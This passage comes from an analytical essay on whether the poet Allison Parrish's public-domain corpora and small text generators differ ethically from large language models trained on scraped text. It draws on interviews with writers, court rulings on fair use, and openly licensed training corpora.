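In the same interview, Parrish described ChatGPT as "taking the last 20 years of the internet and chewing it up" to produce a system that draws on the result. She compared generating text with such a model to running an engine on the gas given off by "decomposing corpses in a graveyard". In both comparisons, the source material is broken down into fuel and its original form cannot be recovered.

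The graveyard is an odd metaphor for a complaint about consent, because most of the people who wrote the last twenty years of the internet are alive, while nearly all the poets in the Gutenberg Poetry Corpus are dead. Parrish's *Articulations* leaves those poets' lines whole, but the network behind her *Variational sestinoid spiral* breaks them down much as ChatGPT does, though on a far smaller scale. If the objection is to burning the dead for fuel, it also applies to that work.

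Parrish was more careful about her own method. She told McNeil that being in the public domain doesn't make a text ethical to use, but "it's a good starting point". She didn't say what else a text needs. She had written something similar in the documentation for her first corpus, but there she was warning users about offensive material. This time she seems to have had the original writers in mind, since she was discussing how to gather training data.

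Two points in the column that sound like Parrish's are McNeil's own. One is the description of Parrish's practice as "small-scale training data gathered with permission". Parrish asked no one's permission for the Gutenberg corpora. The other is McNeil's argument that, because models are trained on wedding photos and rants about delayed flights, regulation should look beyond copyright to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European law on personal data. That law protects only living people, so it would neatly separate ChatGPT from Parrish, but it would do little for a novelist whose characters are invented.

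### "They owe nothing"

Parrish made her most direct statement about consent in *Five albas*, an essay with poems for a 2023 exhibition on Solar Protocol, a network of solar-powered web servers. She begins with criticisms that she calls well known: training costs millions of dollars and emits thousands of tons of carbon, the data favor dominant views, and unaccountable corporations control the models. She then writes that these companies insist a model produces its output as though from nothing, and claim "therefore that they owe nothing" to the people whose data went into it "without consent".

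Parrish's argument depends on the word "therefore", which means that the companies escape the debt by hiding where the words came from. She objects mainly to this concealment, and the lack of consent makes it worse. A company that named every source would address much of her complaint, even if it asked nobody for permission.

In court, the companies argue that their copying is legal because they make something new from the copies, which differs somewhat from her description. But as McNeil points out, OpenAI won't say where its training data comes from. Writers can hardly claim a debt without knowing whether a model used their work. In a statement for New Frameworks, the Brown University project that preserved her corpora, Parrish says that makers of commercial AI are "forcibly drawing artists' and poets' attention away" from what the technology is made of, including its training data. She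 hopes that building a public-domain corpus for poets "counteracts this trend a little".

In the essay, Parrish writes that she admires some work that artists and writers have made with large language models, and that there are reasonable arguments for the models' usefulness. Her objections do not amount to a call for a boycott. As a poet, she is interested in two things she thinks the models erase. One is "transtextuality", by which she means that every text is in conversation with other texts. The other is "materiality", which includes the conditions under which somebody made the text.

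She returned to the subject in February 2024 in a talk at NYU's Digital Theory Lab, "Language Models Can Only Write Ransom Notes". Her opinion of the output had apparently fallen since an earlier essay, "Language models can only write poetry". She also gave the talk to a class at the School for Poetic Computation (SFPC). SFPC's *Experimental Writing through Human-Scale Natural Language Models* (2024) sums up the talk's argument as "all automated text composition is a form of collage". A link post about the talk, *I would prefer for my poems to not also be threats* (2025), takes its title from a remark that explains the ransom-note metaphor.

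If all generated text is collage, then Parrish's own books reuse other people's words just as ChatGPT does, so that reuse can't be what is wrong with ChatGPT. A ransom note is a collage too, but unlike a cut-up poet, its maker cuts letters out of magazines to hide their handwriting and demand something. The comparison fits her complaint in *Five albas* about companies that hide their sources.

### Small corpora, with and without consent

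The poems in *Five albas* come from a handheld machine that Parrish built as an alternative. An alba is a poem in which lovers lament the coming of dawn. Parrish has been assembling a corpus of public-domain albas from scratch, including many that nobody had transcribed into plain text, a job that Gutenberg's volunteers did for her earlier corpora. The machine counts which words follow which in these albas and uses the counts to generate new poems. It has no battery, so it runs only when its solar panel collects enough energy, and it relearns the corpus each time it starts. In *Solar Powered Alba Generator*, the abstract of a talk she gave that July, Parrish (2026) also presents an annotated version of the corpus. The annotations matter because the five poems in the 2023 essay appear without a list of the albas used to generate them.

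The students in the SFPC class in the summer of 2024 consented to the use of their writing, which the poets who wrote the albas could not do. Each student added about 1,000 words of poems, journal entries, essays or longer projects to a shared document, and the class generated new texts from it. Students often spoke up when they heard their own voice in a classmate's poem. SFPC contrasts the exercise with AI models that scrape the internet "non-consensually" (the school's word, not Parrish's). The students knew what the corpus was for, could keep back anything private, and could talk to the people using it, all of which would be hard to arrange for a billion words.

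### What 33 writers would agree to

For *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 writers in the United States and Canada, for about an hour each, on how they think about consent. The group included novelists, poets, journalists and writers of fan fiction. It ranged from people who lived off their creative writing to people who earned almost nothing from it, and from regular users of AI to people who avoided it. The researchers analyzed the interviews as they went along and revised their questions five times in response.

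A study like this can show how writers reason, but not how many hold each view, especially as the researchers recruited some participants through their own networks. For numbers, they cite a 2023 survey of 2,400 Authors Guild members, which found nearly universal opposition to training on authors' work without permission.

The interviews are more mixed. Participants generally expected other writers to learn from their work and imitate it without asking. One novelist called this "being a link in the creative chain", which is close to what Parrish means by transtextuality. Six felt ambivalent or positive about models learning from their writing, even if they had other worries. Two writers whose racial identities are under-represented in literature and in models' output were keen to contribute.

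Many of the writers felt that training showed a lack of respect, whereas a student who imitates a novelist has at least read the book and liked it. A romance novelist compared training to the sale of foreign rights, which a publisher has to negotiate. One essayist had published work throughout their gender transitions and was happy for people to read it online, where they could see when each piece appeared. The essayist feared that a model would lose the dates and that someone could turn the words against their community. This fear illustrates Parrish's point about materiality, and the essayist has more to lose than a dead poet does.

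The writers' conditions for consent varied. Professionals mostly wanted money. One poet said knowing the project's purpose would make opting in much more attractive, and several writers would have given their work to a model that supported literacy. Few expected anyone to meet such conditions. A novelist who liked the idea of credit doubted any user would read a list of 864,000 contributors. A journalist thought a fair share might come to 23 cents and didn't want the check.

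The journalist was right that the share is small. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 0.6 megabytes, a little under a millionth of the 700 gigabytes Gero and colleagues give for GPT-3's training data. Their own figure for the share is nearly a thousand times smaller, because they count each word as one byte and then make an error converting to a percentage. They conclude that writers worry more about the imbalance of power between writers and companies than about the technology. One participant liked the idea of small models for "your friends and groups", which fairly describes Parrish's class.

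### Whether the dead poets are different

Parrish did not ask Longfellow or Ben Jonson for permission to use their lines, so her objection to scraping has to rest on some difference between her corpus and OpenAI's other than whether the writers were asked.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that the training was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence that its model would harm the market for their books. He added that in many circumstances training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal. Neither ruling binds other courts.

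Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. Pollitt (2026), in *AI Is Incapable of Poetry*, wrongly attributes the payment to a court ruling. She writes that she would have refused an offer of $15,000 from Anthropic for five of her pieces.

The sum is far more than 23 cents, but it compensates authors for the piracy, not for training. By Alsup's reasoning, a company can buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train on it without contacting the novelist. That gives the company much the same freedom that the public domain gives Parrish. She has said that legal permission is only a starting point, so she can't rely on it to distinguish her work from the company's.

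Scale is a better candidate, because Parrish can know every alba in her corpus, while no one can read trillions of words. But a large corpus needn't depend on unlicensed text. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including Project Gutenberg. They trained two models on it, each with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), that performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computation. The models are useful, though well short of today's best.

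Even so, an open license is a weak form of consent to training. The Common Pile includes answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users agree that anyone may reuse their posts with credit. Many agreed years before they could have anticipated chatbots, and a chatbot trained on their answers won't normally credit them.

A writer can also be credited without having given permission. The poet Lillian-Yvonne Bertram fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of Gwendolyn Brooks, the first Black poet to win a Pulitzer Prize, and used the resulting model, Warpland 2.0, to write *A Black Story May Contain Sensitive Content* (2024). Some of Brooks's work existed only on paper, so Bertram and two graduate students scanned and typed her books and interviews into a 225,000-word document, according to Reason's *'AI Bullshit' Makes Poets Mad*. Northeastern University's *Exploring GPT3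 Training for ‘Black’ Neural-Network Text Generation* explains that one aim was to give the model a more nuanced and sensitive context for discussing Black people. Bertram also told New Frameworks, about an earlier project, that they hoped to "elevate Gwendolyn Brooks's poetry".

Bertram can say exactly whose labor the added text represents, which is what Parrish had asked of programmers in 2016. But Brooks died in 2000 and her poems are still under copyright, and the reporter for Reason writes that "as far as I can tell" Bertram did not have permission from her estate. Cleveland Review of Books' *The Limits of Artificially Intelligent Poetry* quotes a poem that the Warpland model generated with an attribution to Brooks and the words "Reprinted by permission of Harper & Row", which presumably came from the front or back matter of one of the scanned books.

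The same review complains that Bertram says little about the people and resources behind GPT-3 itself, which is close to Parrish's objection. Bertram names Brooks but not the people whose writing on the web was used to train the model before it was fine-tuned, as with the GPT-2 that Branwen used.

The remaining objection is competition with living writers, and this is where dead writers differ most clearly, since a poet like Longfellow can no longer lose commissions. The romance novelist in the Gero study had asked a financial adviser how soon she could retire, because she expected many people would soon be able to do what she does. Poets have less income to lose, and one in the study had made $20 from poetry in a lifetime. But the threat to jobs doesn't depend on where the training data came from, since a company could train a model entirely on the Common Pile and still use it to replace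 translators. Parrish says she isn't trying to put poets out of work. That assurance is about what she makes, so it would hold whatever corpus she used.

Living writers can also say no, as Pollitt would have. A company that doesn't ask them takes that choice away. Parrish took no such choice from Jonson, though people who feel a kinship with his work may want to see him named.

### Whether a model can only repeat the past

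Parrish also told McNeil that large language models are "inherently conservative", because "they encode the past, literally". In an example from Bertram's book, Bertram prompted the standard GPT-3 with "Tell me a Black story", and it produced one about a poor inner-city family who lose the father in a drive-by shooting, overcome their grief and go on to lead happy lives. Warpland's answers to the same prompt were longer and less predictable, and one urged readers to "go where the fight is really being fought".

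If Parrish meant that a model trained on old text cannot produce new ideas, she was wrong. OpenAI (October 2026) reports in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models had no earlier proof to copy. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Engineers first train such models on existing text, then reward them for solving problems, which can lead the models to methods that nobody has written down. This works well in mathematics because a program can check a proof, whereas no program can check whether a poem is good.

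Her claim holds up better when it is about style. *Making a Literary Future with Artificial Intelligence*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes recent models as more capable but "also more boring". It attributes this to their designers' decisions, including what to train on, whose preferences to tune the model toward and what guardrails to add. If that is right, some of the blandness comes from companies' present choices and would remain even if they replaced the old text with better text. Dan Power goes further in his doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, arguing that AI writing can replicate any quality of human writing. Even if he is right, a model could still produce clichés by default, and a poet would have to work to get anything else out of it, as Bertram did.

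Parrish had to do similar work on her albas, which encode the past at least as literally as ChatGPT does. Before publishing the five poems, she edited the device's output, replaced some old-fashioned phrases and changed some pronouns, to bring the lovers closer to her "values of equity in gender and relationships".
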